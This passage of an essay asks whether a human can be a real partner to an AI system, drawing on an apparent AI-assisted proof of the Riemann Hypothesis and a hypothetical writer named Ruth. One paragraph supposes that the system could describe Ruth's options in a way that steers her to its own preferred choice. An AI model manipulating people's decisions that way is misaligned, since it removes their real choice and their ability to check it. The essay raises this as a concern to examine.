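Gilbert's account fits less well. Alpöge could have dropped the project at any time without owing Claude an explanation. Torres notes that he discussed the timing of the announcement with Anthropic's leadership, but nobody seems to have needed Claude's consent. So by the end, the side that contributed less of the mathematics still had all the authority. A human working with a superintelligence might have less ability and no authority either.

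Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, says mathematicians are used to being both the telescope and the astronomer, and that AI is changing this. If Claude were only the telescope, it would have been Alpöge's instrument, not a partner. But Claude also did some of the astronomer's work by suggesting where to look next. This leaves open whether it could be a partner in Gilbert's sense.

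### A partner who can't follow the work

Mathematicians were already arguing about how to credit work like this. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed. He says that authorship used to combine several roles: having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for mistakes and being able to answer questions about the work. The Riemann proof has separated these roles. Alpöge had much of the original idea and has put his name to the result, but he can't yet answer every question about it.

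Nobody else can understand the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis either. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted his figure of more than 250,000 pages for the written version was a joke, and puts the real length at about 60,000.

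Explaining the proof may give people something to do. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his colleagues to put less weight on proving things first and more on digesting proofs, including finding a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". But AI is helping with this too, so digesting proofs may not remain a human job for long. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, which still leaves thirteen of its steps unproved. The same page reports that on November 25 another group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines.

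Still, a person can be a partner in work she doesn't fully understand. A couple having a house built can't check the engineer's calculations. But if the staircase won't fit and the architect asks whether they would rather lose the pantry or the window seat, they are designing the house with the architect. They are only customers if they choose the number of bedrooms and then hear nothing until they get the keys.

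So a human has to set the goal at the start and keep making choices about it as the work goes on, and those choices have to make a difference. Mathematics offers few such choices once someone has picked a problem, because the hypothesis doesn't change to suit anyone's wishes. That may be partly why Alpöge had so little to do near the end. Ruth's book would offer many more. The system might find that the drowning in her first book was a murder and that the killer's grandchildren still live in the town. She would then have to decide whether to print the killer's name.

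But the system would also describe the options to Ruth, and could do so in a way that led her to choose what it preferred. Alpöge didn't have to take Claude's word for the proof. Rubinstein describes four checks of the Lean proof, one of them using a second, independently written program, and none found an error. Marcus points out that such verification is straightforward in mathematics and difficult elsewhere. No program can certify that the system has described Ruth's options fairly. She could ask a rival system or the local archivist, which is a much weaker check but better than none. If she had no way to test what the system told her, she would be approving its decisions rather than sharing in them.

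Her usefulness wouldn't give her standing in any case. It gives the system a reason to deal with her only until it can get the same help more easily elsewhere. Bees can't hold a beekeeper to anything, even though he has an excellent reason to look after them. A stronger party may well enter a partnership because the weaker one is useful, and that usefulness may give the weaker one some bargaining power over the terms. But once Jack has set out with Sue, her claim that he should wait for her doesn't depend on her being useful to him, and she needs that claim most when she is the slower walker.
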